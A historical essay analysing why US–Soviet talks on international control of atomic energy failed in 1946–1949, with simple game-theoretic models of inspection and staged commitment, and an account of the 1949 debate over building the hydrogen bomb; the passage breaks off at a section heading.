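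The commission listed other problems. The Hanford reactors were in a precarious state, the method of extracting plutonium was wasteful, and some bomb parts were running short. Oak Ridge was producing uranium-235 smoothly, but the only bomb that used it alone was the inefficient gun design dropped on Hiroshima. Many leading scientists had left Los Alamos. According to Correll (2015), a former editor of *Air Force Magazine*, the Air Force had few B-29s modified to carry atomic bombs and few trained crews.

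The Act required the president to decide at least once a year how many weapons to make, which should have brought all this to Truman's attention. But the Senate spent the winter arguing over whether Lilienthal was fit for his post, and the order for 1947 was not ready until April. When Truman told Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not "throw away our gun", he apparently did not know how few bombs the country had.

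None of this was deliberate restraint. In September 1945 the Army Air Forces sent Groves a study of how many bombs the nation's security required. *Atomic Bomb Production* (Groves and Norstad, 1945) shows that he thought the number excessive but did not question the need for a stockpile. In March 1947 the commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, ranked reviving weapons work at Los Alamos above everything else. Tests in the Pacific in the spring of 1948 proved designs that used both materials more efficiently, and production rose tenfold that year.

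Bush and Groves had suggested in November 1945 that the United States leave bombs unassembled during the talks as a gesture, and through neglect it had come close to doing so. It got no diplomatic credit for this because Soviet officials saw the explosions at Bikini, while the small size of the stockpile was secret.

### Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb

Stimson told Truman in April 1945 that scientists in many countries already knew parts of the process of making a bomb, even if few knew all of it. The bombing of Hiroshima then revealed the most valuable fact, that a bomb would work. The rest was a great deal of engineering knowledge. A rival could steal some of it, read some in the Smyth Report, and rediscover the remainder with time and money. Politicians and newspapers nevertheless talked about "the atomic secret" as if it were a formula that someone could lock in a safe or hand over.

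People who knew this still disagreed about how much time. The historian Michael Gordin collected many of the forecasts in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and Correll gives those of the armed services.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Year implied |
|---|---|---|
| Groves, September 1945 | Seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952–1955 |
| Szilard, October 1945 | Perhaps six years | 1951 |
| Groves, November 1945 | Fifteen to twenty years if done in secret, probably twenty | 1960–1965 |
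| Senator Vandenberg, December 1945 | Perhaps two years | 1947 |
| The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, 1946 | Five years | 1951 |
| The physicist Arthur Compton, May 1948 | At least four years, and possibly not before 1970 | 1952 or later |
| CIA, 1948 and 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | 1950–1953 |
| Air Force, Army and Navy | | 1952, 1960 and 1965 |

Almost everyone predicted too late a date for the first Soviet bomb, and people with more access to secrets tended to be less accurate. Gordin attributes this partly to disagreement over what would be difficult. Physicists thought it was the physics, and they had met and respected their Soviet colleagues before the war. Groves, who thought it was the industry, also knew about the Trust's control of uranium, which most of the others did not. According to War on the Rocks, he grew more confident in his estimate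 with each industrialist who testified in 1945 about building his plants.

In June 1948 Groves told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union could not have built a bomb within a decade even if the United States had sent it the complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered. He said the drawings for Oak Ridge alone would weigh more than 230 tons. This was in effect his answer to the question of espionage, though Gordin found no sign that he had allowed for spying in his forecasts. Soviet engineers could make their own drawings once they knew which methods worked and roughly how.

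Groves was right that uranium and industry would be the main obstacles to the Soviet programme. The physicists' estimate was closer partly by luck, because they gave those obstacles less weight. Groves misjudged the politics: he considered what a ruined economy could do under normal conditions, but Stalin could take labour, ore and whole factories from half of Europe without asking anyone. Groves had written down the condition under which he would be wrong, in his remark about disregarding costs. Eight days later he told a public meeting in Washington that the bomb was a problem for his listeners' grandchildren.

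The intelligence agencies had little evidence to correct him with, and the United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union. The CIA's analysts warned that their long-range figures were "at best educated guesswork". The CIA later acknowledged that they had still repeated the same dates in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the test. Gordin points out that the forecast of 1950 to 1953 ran from five years after the first American bomb to five years after the date of writing. Forecasters had fallen into the habit of saying five years, and they seldom specified whether they meant a first test, a stockpile or a weapon that could reach America, so they could agree on the number while meaning different things. The services also had interests at stake. The Air Force, which would carry the bombs, expected an early Soviet weapon, and the Navy, which had reason to fear being sidelined,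 expected a late one.

Soviet ministers hinted more than once that the American monopoly on the bomb was over. Molotov said in November 1947 that the secret of the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret", but few in Washington believed him. The Soviet government did not announce its first test when it took place.

These errors made delay look low-risk. The UNAEC admitted an impasse 23 months after Baruch's speech. Those months would have been about a tenth of the remaining American monopoly if Groves's estimate of twenty years had been right, but they turned out to be about three fifths of it. A government that expected a Soviet bomb in 1949 might have offered better terms in 1946, or it might have become more frightened and offered worse ones.

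### Preventive war

A country with a temporary monopoly on a weapon is tempted to use it before the monopoly ends. Groves wrote in a memorandum of January 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would let only firm and trusted allies make atomic weapons, and would destroy any other country's capacity to make them before it became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued several times between 1945 and 1948 that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control. Some American officers and politicians held similar views. None of this became policy. When the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested in August 1950 that the country should be willing to start a war to compel peace, Truman's government disowned the speech. A few days later, Truman told the nation that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

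Moral revulsion, probably sincere, was one reason the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, but an attack was also impractical. In 1946 and 1947 it would have relied on about a dozen unassembled bombs and a handful of aircraft. The Americans did not know where the Soviet plants were because they had no agents on the ground. Soviet troops in Germany could have responded by marching west against armies that the Americans and British were sending home. By the time the United States had 170 bombs, the Soviet Union had tested one of its own.

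The optimistic forecasts also made an American attack less likely, because a president who expected to be safe until the 1960s had little reason to start a war in 1947. Better intelligence might have made the United States keener to reach an agreement, but it would also have strengthened the argument for attacking.

Baruch's penalties, which could have meant war, were a legal version of the same idea, except that the United States would have bound itself by them too.

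### What the monopoly gained in bargaining

Byrnes had expected the bomb to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. Stalin expected him to use it this way and prepared for it. According to Holloway, Soviet policy after Hiroshima gave priority to building a bomb as quickly as possible and, in the meantime, to denying the Americans any diplomatic advantage from theirs. The second aim required Soviet leaders to show no fear. Stalin reproached Molotov for being soft towards the West and told a journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves.

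Stalin could do this because he did not think the Americans would attack. They were demobilising, and he expected the next great war in twenty or thirty years, when Germany and Japan had recovered. A threat gives little leverage in negotiations when neither side expects it to be carried out. The American monopoly may even have been counterproductive, because Stalin believed that any concession would encourage the Americans to go on intimidating him. This gave him a reason to refuse terms that he might otherwise have considered.

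It is hard to find anything the Soviet Union gave up because of the bomb. At Moscow in December 1945, it was Byrnes who conceded the Security Council's role. Holloway found that the two governments never discussed the substance of the atomic question with each other between Hiroshima and the opening of the UNAEC, so the Americans never said what they wanted in return for restraint.

Whether or not it won concessions, the bomb may have deterred a Soviet move into Western Europe, or given the Americans the confidence to guarantee the region's defence after sending most of their soldiers home. If Stalin did not want a war anyway, there was little to deter. He blockaded Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had atomic weapons, but avoided turning the blockade into a war. The Cold War International History Project reported in 1994 that the archives had released nothing on the nuclear side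 of that crisis. Without such papers, historians can only guess how the bomb affected his caution.

### Causation

The failure of the talks did not start the Soviet programme, because the main Soviet decisions came before the deadlock of December 1946. Stalin authorised research in 1942, ordered the crash programme in August 1945, removed the limits on spending in January 1946 and set the test dates that June. After the deadlock, the programme fell behind its timetable. The Wilson Center also quotes Gromyko's later judgement that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons".

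The American side fits the idea of a race less well. From 1945 to 1947 the Soviet Union was racing a rival whose own programme had almost stopped, much as the Manhattan Project had once raced Germany, though the Americans, unlike the Germans, had bombs and had used two of them. Stalin was reacting to Hiroshima, and slower American production would not have reassured him even if he had known about it. The large rise in American output in 1948 and 1949 came from better designs, a repaired industry and a growing fear of Soviet power in general. It was not a response to a Soviet bomb, since Washington did not think one existed.

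The talks could still have slowed the arms race. When Baruch and Gromyko spoke in June 1946, the Soviet Union had no working reactor and no plutonium of its own, and the United States had fewer than ten bombs. If an agreement had stopped production then, there would have been very little to dismantle. By the autumn of 1949, both countries were making plutonium and had tested a bomb.

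## Why the talks failed and whether they could have succeeded

In January 1948, four months before the UNAEC admitted an impasse, Robert Oppenheimer wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Soviet non-cooperation was a very important part of why control had failed. But he thought Americans still had to ask why they had not succeeded in something that mattered so much to them. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) reports that he criticized the United States for relying on United Nations forums with no real diplomatic power instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly, and for preaching openness while guarding its secrets. Historians still disagree about how to divide the blame.

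### Stalin's aims

The simplest explanation is that Stalin would have refused any plan that denied him a bomb. David Holloway's work on the Soviet programme supports this, since the crash effort began ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on several historians, add that Stalin does not seem to have feared the bomb's destructive power or an arms race. He expected to catch up, or to compensate with larger armies. He treated "scientific exchange" as a way to extract American knowledge, and he opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil.

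Stalin also had domestic reasons to refuse. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, argued that Stalin mainly wanted absolute power at home, which required foreign enemies to justify it and minimal contact with Westerners. Resident inspectors would have threatened that isolation even if they had found nothing. Maxim Litvinov, a veteran Soviet diplomat, privately told an American correspondent in 1946 that Western concessions would only lead to more Soviet demands.

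Gromyko's later testimony, the most quoted evidence, is weaker than it looks. He was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, but he added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. That leaves open what Stalin would have done if he had expected Truman to disarm. Jervis argues that American disarmament would not have been enough, because Americans would still have known how to build bombs, and Stalin in particular could not have felt safe while only capitalists knew. But Soviet spies had already stolen much of that knowledge by 1946, so Stalin mainly lacked production plants and experience.

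### American terms

Other historians put more of the blame on what Washington offered. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock's *Nuclear Apartheid* for the view that Baruch designed his plan as an obvious propaganda ploy. They cite Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* for the milder charge that Baruch and his team wanted control only if the United States did not have to compromise on anything substantial. They also cite Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko on how important it was to American officials that Moscow take the blame if the talks failed. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating only for propaganda.

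American officials had reasons to keep the bomb. With American troops going home, many officials saw atomic weapons as Western Europe's main protection against a Soviet invasion. Some thought the monopoly gave them diplomatic leverage, and most expected it to last much longer than it did. Groves held that the United States could give up the bomb only once the world had an enforceable ban on war, which he did not expect to happen.

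Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos whom Summerscales interviewed, calls the plan a "long shot" and says people generally accepted that the Soviets would reject Western inspectors and sanctions they could not veto. His account supports Herken's charge better than Maddock's, because expecting a refusal is different from wanting one. Baruch had first wanted to propose abolishing all weapons, and he fought his own government's experts over penalties that he seems to have thought essential. He behaved stubbornly in defense of a bad plan, but there is little sign that he wanted it to fail.

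Alex Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025) makes it harder to see Truman as a cynic, arguing that he detested nuclear weapons. According to the review *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, Truman ordered an end to atomic bombing the day after Nagasaki, citing the horror of killing so many people. He did not think secrecy would stop the Soviets from building a bomb, but he hoped diplomacy could prevent an arms race. Ross lists the appointment of Baruch among Truman's missteps, many of which Truman made under anti-communist pressure at home.

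Lewis, by contrast, says Truman was never really willing to give up the stockpile and share secrets with Moscow. Both accounts can be true, because a president can hate a weapon and still refuse to give it up. Truman told Baruch in July 1946 that he would not part with the bomb until he was sure nobody else could build one. Wellerstein's strongest evidence is that Truman kept the bombs out of military hands, which required no agreement with Stalin.

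### Muddle and personality

Zaidi and Dafoe also describe many blunders. Truman absorbed only short briefings. He disliked Oppenheimer from their first private meeting, later called him a "cry-baby scientist", and kept him away from policy after the Acheson–Lilienthal report. He soon regretted choosing Baruch, who he thought craved public recognition. Baruch emphasized the veto so much in public that he left himself little room to compromise on it.

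The scientists who might have improved the plan were busy with a domestic fight, because Congress was deciding in the same months whether soldiers or civilians should run the American atomic programme. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, found that scientists gave this fight far more energy and thought than they gave to American plans for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe think the overlap also deepened partisan divisions, since Republicans who sided with the military on the domestic law tended to side with it on international control too.

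Each government also misread the other. When Molotov reached New York in October 1946, his conciliatory remarks led American officials to expect a mild speech, but he attacked the Baruch plan and called Baruch conceited. Roosevelt would not necessarily have managed the talks better than Truman. Zaidi and Dafoe believe he would probably have acted differently, but Craig and Radchenko judge that Truman was more inclined to cooperate at the start of his presidency than Roosevelt was at the end of his.

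The best evidence that muddled policymaking spoiled a real chance is Summerscales's statement that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal report but rejected Baruch's version at once. But the report committed nobody to anything, so the Soviets could show interest without giving anything up. Like Baruch's plan, it would have sent foreign geologists across the Soviet Union while leaving Washington to decide when to stop making bombs. Muddle helps explain why the American plan got worse between March and June 1946, but it does not show that Stalin would have accepted the better version. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer and better-informed policy would probably not have produced an agreement.

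### Fear or conflicting aims

Reassurance might have worked if the two governments mainly feared each other, but it would have helped much less if they wanted incompatible things. Jervis, who had done more than anyone to develop the idea of the security dilemma, asked in 2001 whether it explained the Cold War and concluded that it mostly did not. The historian Francis Gavin recalled in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* being stunned by this conclusion. Jervis admitted in *Psychology and Security* that he had answered the question differently over the years.

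Fear and ambition can look alike from outside, so Jervis turned to the private record. In a true security dilemma, that record should show that both governments feared aggression, saw their own conduct as defending the status quo, and would have welcomed steps to stabilise it.

American leaders come fairly close to this description. In 1945 they had most of what they valued and would gladly have kept the world as it was. But they believed Moscow would keep pushing, so they set out to reduce Soviet power and influence, and made this a formal objective in 1948. Jervis wrote that fear "motivated the United States to seek gains", and the effects of this policy were hard to distinguish from those of expansion.

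Soviet leaders fit the description badly. They thought history was moving towards communism and that they had a duty to help it along, so a permanent status quo made little sense to them. Stalin tried to exploit openings in northern Iran, Turkey and Korea. He held back in Greece, but he showed restraint mainly where he expected strong Western resistance. When he did fear an attack, in the early 1950s, the fear seems to have made him more cautious, whereas the spiral model predicts greater hostility.

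Jervis allowed for an intermediate case, which he called a "deep" security dilemma. Both sides would give up expansion in exchange for safety, but shifts in power, new technology, events outside their control or their own demanding ideas of safety make that bargain impossible. Historians can find missed opportunities in an ordinary security dilemma, which is based on mistrust, but not in a deep one. He concluded that the root of the Cold War was "at best" a clash of social systems. He thought the United States could have done more to calm Soviet fears of its nuclear monopoly, but he could not imagine any reasonable effort that would have persuaded Moscow to forgo nuclear weapons.

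This argument is persuasive about Stalin, though the evidence is uneven. Jervis conceded that Soviet documents reveal little about how much Soviet leaders feared the West or when, and that even complete records might not show what they would have done in other circumstances. Governments with incompatible aims can also share an interest in limiting a particular weapon. Jervis thought the arms competition came closer to a security dilemma after the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union had acquired a second-strike capability. By then both sides had thousands of warheads, and it was far too late to keep the bomb out of national control.

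### The monitoring trade-off

Two governments that both wanted control would still have faced the problem that Coe and Vaynman (2019) describe in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They find the usual explanation for the failure of arms control, that states fear secret cheating, incomplete because a state can choose how visible its arming is. It can admit inspectors everywhere, and if they are certain to catch a violation, neither side needs to trust the other. Since arming is expensive, both should prefer such a deal. In their formal model, this holds however decisive the new weapon would be, because a state that breaks the deal under perfect inspection gets no more of a head start than it would by arming openly without a deal.

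Inspectors who check whether a state is complying also learn where its factories and bases are and how weak its forces may be, and their own government can use this information in a war or an arms race. A workable deal therefore has to meet two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, the chance of catching a violation must be high enough to deter cheating. Under the security requirement, inspectors must not learn so much that their government would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If deterring cheating takes more inspection than the security requirement allows, no deal is possible.

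A simplified example shows how this can happen. Let *t* be the chance that inspectors catch a secret bomb programme. A state that cheats gains 6 if it escapes detection and loses 2 if it is caught, so it will comply if 6(1 − *t*) ≤ 2*t*, or *t* ≥ 0.75. The inspecting state values the deal at 5. It values attacking or outbuilding the other state at 2 + 6*t*, because the access that exposes cheating also exposes targets. It will keep the deal only if 2 + 6*t* ≤ 5, or *t* ≤ 0.5. No level of inspection meets both conditions. If the same access revealed half as much of military value, the second condition would become 2 + 3*t* ≤ 5, which holds for every possible *t*. Any inspection with at least a 0.75 chance of catching a secret programme would then work.

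The severity of the trade-off depends on the weapon and the state. Weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods need more intrusive inspection. A closed state has more to lose from each inspection, especially if it keeps other secrets at the same sites. Coe and Vaynman think a ban on producing fissile material is fairly easy to monitor, because the plants are large and few, but a ban on turning that material into bombs is much harder to monitor.

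By that standard the consultants of 1946 were right to concentrate on mines and plants. But to find hidden plants, inspectors would have had to search the whole Soviet Union. Secrecy was the plants' main protection, because the United States had atomic bombs but did not know where to aim them. A survey of the kind Baruch proposed could have revealed the targets. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given the United States enough information without looking to the Soviet Union like a threat to its existence.

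American officials recognised the same problem. Coe and Vaynman's appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* describes a 1951 CIA estimate in which analysts warned that freer inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but would also expose more American secrets. The analysts recommended restricting inspectors' access to technical data, even though they thought only unrestricted inspection could ensure full Soviet disclosure. They expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research, and the United States to gain more from what inspectors happened to notice, since it knew so little about Soviet society. In 1959 the Soviet government told the United Nations that inspections before disarmament was complete could damage a state's security, and proposed expanding inspection as disarmament progressed.

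A state may therefore turn inspectors away even if it isn't hiding the weapon they are looking for. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein's Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also guarded Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams while trying to help overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons. Stalin, by contrast, did have a secret bomb programme. He had reason both to hide it and to protect his regime from spies, so we cannot tell from his refusal alone which mattered more.

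A neutral body could get round the trade-off by inspecting each state and reporting only whether it is complying. The Atomic Development Authority could have done this, but Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides have to trust such a body. In 1946 Skobeltsyn, the Soviet delegation's scientific adviser, expected that any control organisation would probably be American in practice. This fear was reasonable, given how the United Nations voted in those years.

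Instruments can also help if they reveal only what an agreement covers. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American officials devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that more powerful instruments are not always better, because they may also be more useful for spying. But a sensor at a factory gate would not have found the undeclared plants that worried Americans in 1946.

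Coe and Vaynman's theory explains the talks only if both governments were open to a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* puts this condition ahead of any question of enforcement. In the model, the inspecting state also gives the other state better terms in their wider disputes in return for its restraint. Baruch offered Moscow a share in peaceful atomic energy but no concession over Germany or Iran. Even with perfect inspection, Stalin might have thought the offer too small.

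### Commitment across stages

The parties also had to decide who would take the first risk. Suppose completed control is worth 10 to Moscow and having its own bomb is worth 6. If Moscow discloses its mines and plants and Washington then quits the process, Moscow gets 0. Let *p* be Moscow's estimate of the chance that Washington will complete the process. Joining is worth 10*p*, so Moscow joins only if *p* is above 0.6.

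Washington also values completed control at 10, but keeping its lead is worth 7. If it gives up its bombs and Moscow has a hidden programme, it gets 0. It would therefore join only if it thought the chance of Soviet compliance was above 0.7. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how both governments could prefer control to every alternative and still refuse it. If each thought the other had a 50% chance of complying, neither would join.

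The incentive to keep a promise to finish can also weaken partway through. Once Moscow has disclosed its plants, Washington knows where they are, and the value of its alternative may rise from 7 to 8.5. It then needs a confidence of 0.85 to continue, where 0.7 would have been enough at the start. Disclosure therefore makes the United States less likely to finish, and Moscow can foresee this before it signs. Even if Truman was sincere in 1946, he could not bind the president or Congress of 1950. In its first detailed attack on the Baruch plan, which Zaidi and Dafoe cite, *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process.

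Changing the order of the stages changes *s*, the value each side has left if the other stops. The confidence a government needs in the other side is (*a* − *s*)/(10 − *s*), where *a* is the value of its alternative. In the table, *s* is 0 for a side that is fully exposed, 5 for one that gives up little until late, and 4 when the two sides alternate in small steps.

| Order of stages | Moscow's *s* | Confidence Moscow needs | Washington's *s* | Confidence Washington needs |
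|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both take their main risk at once | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Soviet disclosure first, American bombs last | 0 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.4 |
| American bombs first, Soviet disclosure last | 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Small steps, taken in turn | 4 | 0.33 | 4 | 0.5 |

Baruch's order of steps put most of the risk on Moscow, while Gromyko's put most of it on Washington. If each government had seen a 0.55 probability that the other was acting in good faith, Moscow would have rejected Baruch's order and Washington would have rejected Gromyko's, but both would have accepted small steps taken in turn. The timetable Wallace wanted in the treaty would have left the order of steps unchanged but given Moscow a reason to raise *p*, its estimate of the probability of Washington's good faith, because missing a date would have clearly breached the treaty.

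The exchange was hard to break into small steps because some of what the two sides had to offer could not easily be divided or taken back. The United States could have handed over its plants one at a time and rebuilt them if the deal collapsed, but the Soviet Union could not have made the location of a plant secret again after revealing it. The closest approach to a gradual exchange might have been to survey the Soviet Union region by region, with the Authority taking over an American plant after each region was surveyed.

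The United States could also have offered to stop making bombs during the talks. It built only four in 1947, so it would have given up very little by stopping, and the offer would therefore have been weak evidence of American intentions. Inspectors sent to confirm the halt would also have discovered how small the stockpile was.

The calculation also helps show where the historians disagree. Gromyko's testimony and Jervis's argument imply that Stalin valued completed control at less than 6, in which case no value of *p* could have persuaded him. If Washington preferred its monopoly to completed control, as Maddock's account suggests, Moscow was right to put *p* low. Historians who blame muddle are in effect saying that both governments would have accepted some order of stages that nobody proposed. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were at work and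 any one might have been enough.

### What would have had to be different

Zaidi and Dafoe list five changes that might have made control possible, all of which they consider unlikely. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the outcome, since this is a single case and one large shock could have changed the result.

The talks might have succeeded if the Soviet Union had been willing to accept a junior place in the world. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. His actual successors in 1953 are some guide. Jervis found that they saw better prospects for peace than Stalin had, but largely because of their own growing nuclear arsenal, and that they still would not pass up chances to expand. Successors in 1945 would have had no arsenal to reassure them. They might have negotiated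 more politely, and perhaps let in more foreigners, but they probably would not have given up on building a bomb.

Agreement might also have been easier if the two countries had clashed less over Europe and Asia. Roosevelt had hoped for a loose Soviet sphere in Eastern Europe, where governments would avoid threatening Moscow but otherwise run their own affairs, much as Finland later did. Jervis thought both great powers might have accepted this, but local politics, which no atomic treaty could have changed, made it impossible. Most people in the region were hostile to the Soviet Union, Moscow tolerated almost no dissent, and few local leaders were strong enough to satisfy both Moscow and their own people.

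If the two sides had been equal in both atomic and conventional forces, they could have made matching concessions. In 1946 the Americans had the bombs and the Soviets had the larger army in Europe, and it was hard to say how many divisions a bomb was worth. But atomic equality would have required a Soviet bomb, so the obvious bargain would have been a limit on numbers. In Coe and Vaynman's model, limits are easier to monitor than abolition, because a few hidden bombs matter much less to a state that is allowed a hundred of its own. Equality therefore makes arms control more plausible, but the bargain would give up the 1946 aim of having no national bombs at all.

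Zaidi and Dafoe also imagine leaders who were far more worried about a nuclear arms race. In the stages calculation, this would raise the value of completed control. If that value rose from 10 to 20 for both sides, with everything else as in the first row of the table, the confidence each side needed would halve, from 0.6 to 0.3 for Moscow and from 0.7 to 0.35 for Washington. Of the five changes, this one would require the least from the world outside the two governments. Bohr and Stimson already had this fear. But Stalin would have had to share it, and he seems not to have been very afraid. The same fear could also have strengthened the argument for preventive war.

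The remaining possibility is a successful American strike on the Soviet programme, or threats strong enough to stop it. The United States had neither the bombs nor the targets for such a strike in 1946. Success would have given it an enforced monopoly rather than international control.

All five would have changed what the two governments wanted or how strong they were. Better diplomacy alone probably could not have kept the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Smaller gains, such as a later Soviet test or a pause in production, are easier to imagine, though there is little evidence either way.

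Even if the talks had produced an agreement, Zaidi and Dafoe think it might soon have broken down, because monitoring was difficult and politics could shift in either country. A treaty signed at the end of 1946 would have faced the Berlin blockade within two years and the Korean War within four. According to Ross, Wellerstein finds that the Korean War wore away Truman's early optimism. By then, the American plan would have placed plants capable of making bomb material in several countries, and each government would have had to trust the others not to seize the plants on their territory during a war.

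Still, Stalin's rejection of Baruch's plan is weak evidence of how he would have responded to a better one. The United States never offered him a halt in bomb-making or a dated timetable, and it never took up Oppenheimer's idea of settling the matter with him directly.

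## The decision to build the hydrogen bomb, 1949–1955

After the first Soviet atomic test, most American proposals for a response called for more uranium, plutonium and atomic bombs. The physicist Edward Teller wanted an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, an idea he had worked on since 1942 and that officials then called the Super. Truman ordered work on it on 31 January 1950. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, argued in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the American and Soviet governments may have missed a great opportunity for arms control before either had tested a hydrogen bomb.

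### How a hydrogen bomb works

A hydrogen bomb combines fission with fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. The basic fuel is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Its nuclei repel one another and fuse only at hundreds of millions of degrees, hence the name "thermonuclear". The plan in 1949 was to use a fission bomb to supply this heat. Tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, fuses at a lower temperature and could help ignite the deuterium, but it has to be made in reactors.

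The yield of a fission bomb has a practical ceiling, because the core must be kept from sustaining a chain reaction until the moment of firing, and this becomes harder as the core grows. The large all-fission bomb that the United States tested in November 1952 yielded 500 kilotons, equivalent to 500,000 tons of TNT. Deuterium, the fuel for a hydrogen bomb, does not react until it is ignited, so designers can keep adding more if they can ignite it and keep it burning. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein 1989) also puts deuterium's cost at cents per gram, compared with hundreds of dollars for fissile material.

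The area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its yield. The radius of blast damage increases roughly with the cube root of the yield *Y*, so the area increases roughly with *Y*^(2/3). A bomb 100 times as powerful as another destroys about 22 times the area, and one 1,000 times as powerful destroys about 100 times the area.

### The advisers' report of 30 October 1949

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) put the question to its General Advisory Committee of scientists, which Oppenheimer chaired. Eight of the nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. The committee's report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) called for more fissile material, atomic weapons for the battlefield, and work on "boosting", which uses a little fusion fuel to make a fission bomb more efficient. The members gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years if the country made a concerted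 effort. They added that only a test explosion could show whether a design worked.

None of the eight would endorse a high-priority programme. They all hoped the world could avoid the weapon and thought it would be wrong to commit the country to an all-out effort at that moment. They asked the government to declassify enough about the Super to explain its policy publicly. But they disagreed about whether an American refusal to build the weapon should depend on what the Soviet Union did.

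Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unconditional refusal to develop the Super. In their annex they wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide", because its purpose was to devastate a vast area and its power had no inherent limit. They also feared the radioactivity from even a few explosions. They thought the United States could help limit "the totality of war" by setting an example of restraint. They argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from building the weapon, and that the large American stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective in reprisal as a Super.

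In a separate annex, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted Truman to say publicly that starting to develop it was wrong. They also suggested inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop or build it. They argued that even without control machinery, the United States could very probably detect another power's test, and it could retaliate with atomic bombs.

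Fermi and Rabi condemned the weapon but also offered a bargain. If building it was wrong in any light, a Soviet refusal to sign could not justify building it. The main report treats their position as conditional on the Soviet response, and Galison and Bernstein write that Fermi reluctantly concluded that America would have to build the Super if the Soviets did.

The claim about reprisal was more solid than it may look. The United States had 170 atomic bombs at the end of 1949, and Fermi and Rabi expected a Super to destroy 150 to 1,000 square miles. If the atomic bombs were typical of the day, together they could destroy about as much area as eight Supers at the low end of that range, or fewer than two at the high end. But few cities covered even 150 square miles, so much of a Super's extra destruction would have fallen on countryside, and several atomic bombs could have destroyed the same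 city.

The advisers' case depended on the threat of atomic attack deterring Stalin from using a Super, not on atomic bombs being able to win a war. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff had concluded that even atomic bombing of seventy Soviet cities would not be enough to win.

### The case for the Super

Lewis Strauss, one of the AEC's five commissioners, had opened the campaign on 5 October with a memorandum to his colleagues. He wanted to commit talent and money on a scale comparable, if necessary, to the effort that had produced the first atomic bomb, because that was "the way to stay ahead". Teller and the Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez were soon lobbying in Washington. Herbert York, a physicist who later directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, summarised their case in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). They thought the Soviets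 would build the bomb sooner or later, so holding back would make the United States a second-class power at best and amount to surrender at worst. They saw no moral difference between developing this weapon and developing any other.

Teller's argument dated from October 1945, when he told Fermi that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, scientists could only delay it by some years. He thought international control would be more stable if governments knew the full extent of the danger.

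Strauss also wrote in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) that military experts had persuaded him the Super could be critically useful against a large enemy force, including one trying to land in America. He added that people had once described the atomic bomb, too, as a weapon of unprecedented destruction. He noted that some of the advisers who now opposed the Super had told the government in June 1945 that thermonuclear reactions were among the most important subjects to study. He was right about their record, since Oppenheimer and Conant had supported research on the weapon from early 1947 until September 1949, and Fermi had urged work on it.

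Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, sent Truman a 5,000-word letter, *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President*, which called the decision one of the gravest ever to face an American president. He argued that catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets got the Super first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were cooler and did not ask for a crash programme, but they said it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. Their paper, which General Omar Bradley signed for them, added that American restraint would not stop others from developing it, and that this and their other military reasons decisively outweighed the moral objections.

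The AEC split three to two. In November, Lilienthal sent Truman a memorandum, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), in which he and two other commissioners recommended against the weapon "at this time". All five accepted that by 1956 a Super programme might let the United States destroy little more area in retaliation than it could by making more fission bombs. They also noted that a ship could carry a Super too big for any aircraft, which might make the United States more vulnerable than Russia.

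The two commissioners on the other side, Strauss and Gordon Dean, did not want to start at once either. They proposed using the prospect of the Super to reopen talks with Moscow, through secret diplomatic channels, on controlling weapons of mass destruction. The United States would go ahead only if this failed or looked unlikely to work soon.

### Truman's decision and NSC-68

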